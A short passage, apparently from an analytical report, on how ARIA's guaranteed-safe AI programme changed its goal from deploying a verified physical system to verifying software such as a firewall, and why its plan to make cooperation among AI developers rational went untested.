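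ARIA also replaced the goal of putting a verified physical system into everyday use. The new goal is easier to reach, since DARPA has already applied its HACMS tools to satellites and self-driving military trucks. It is also less informative about guaranteed-safe AI, because the model used to verify a firewall has to describe computers and messages, but not weather, patients or drivers' behaviour. Success would show that AI can make verified software affordable, but not whether anyone can build a sufficiently accurate model of a physical system.

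The plan to make cooperation rational needed time for demonstrations to change people's expectations, and AI advanced too quickly for that. Its central claim was never tested, because the programme did not produce the controller or the commercial results that might have persuaded rivals to wait.

Ammann's thesis keeps energy, transport and medical devices as later targets. It leaves open whether ARIA will invite more applications in 2027, and teams that started then would have less than a year before the programme ends.
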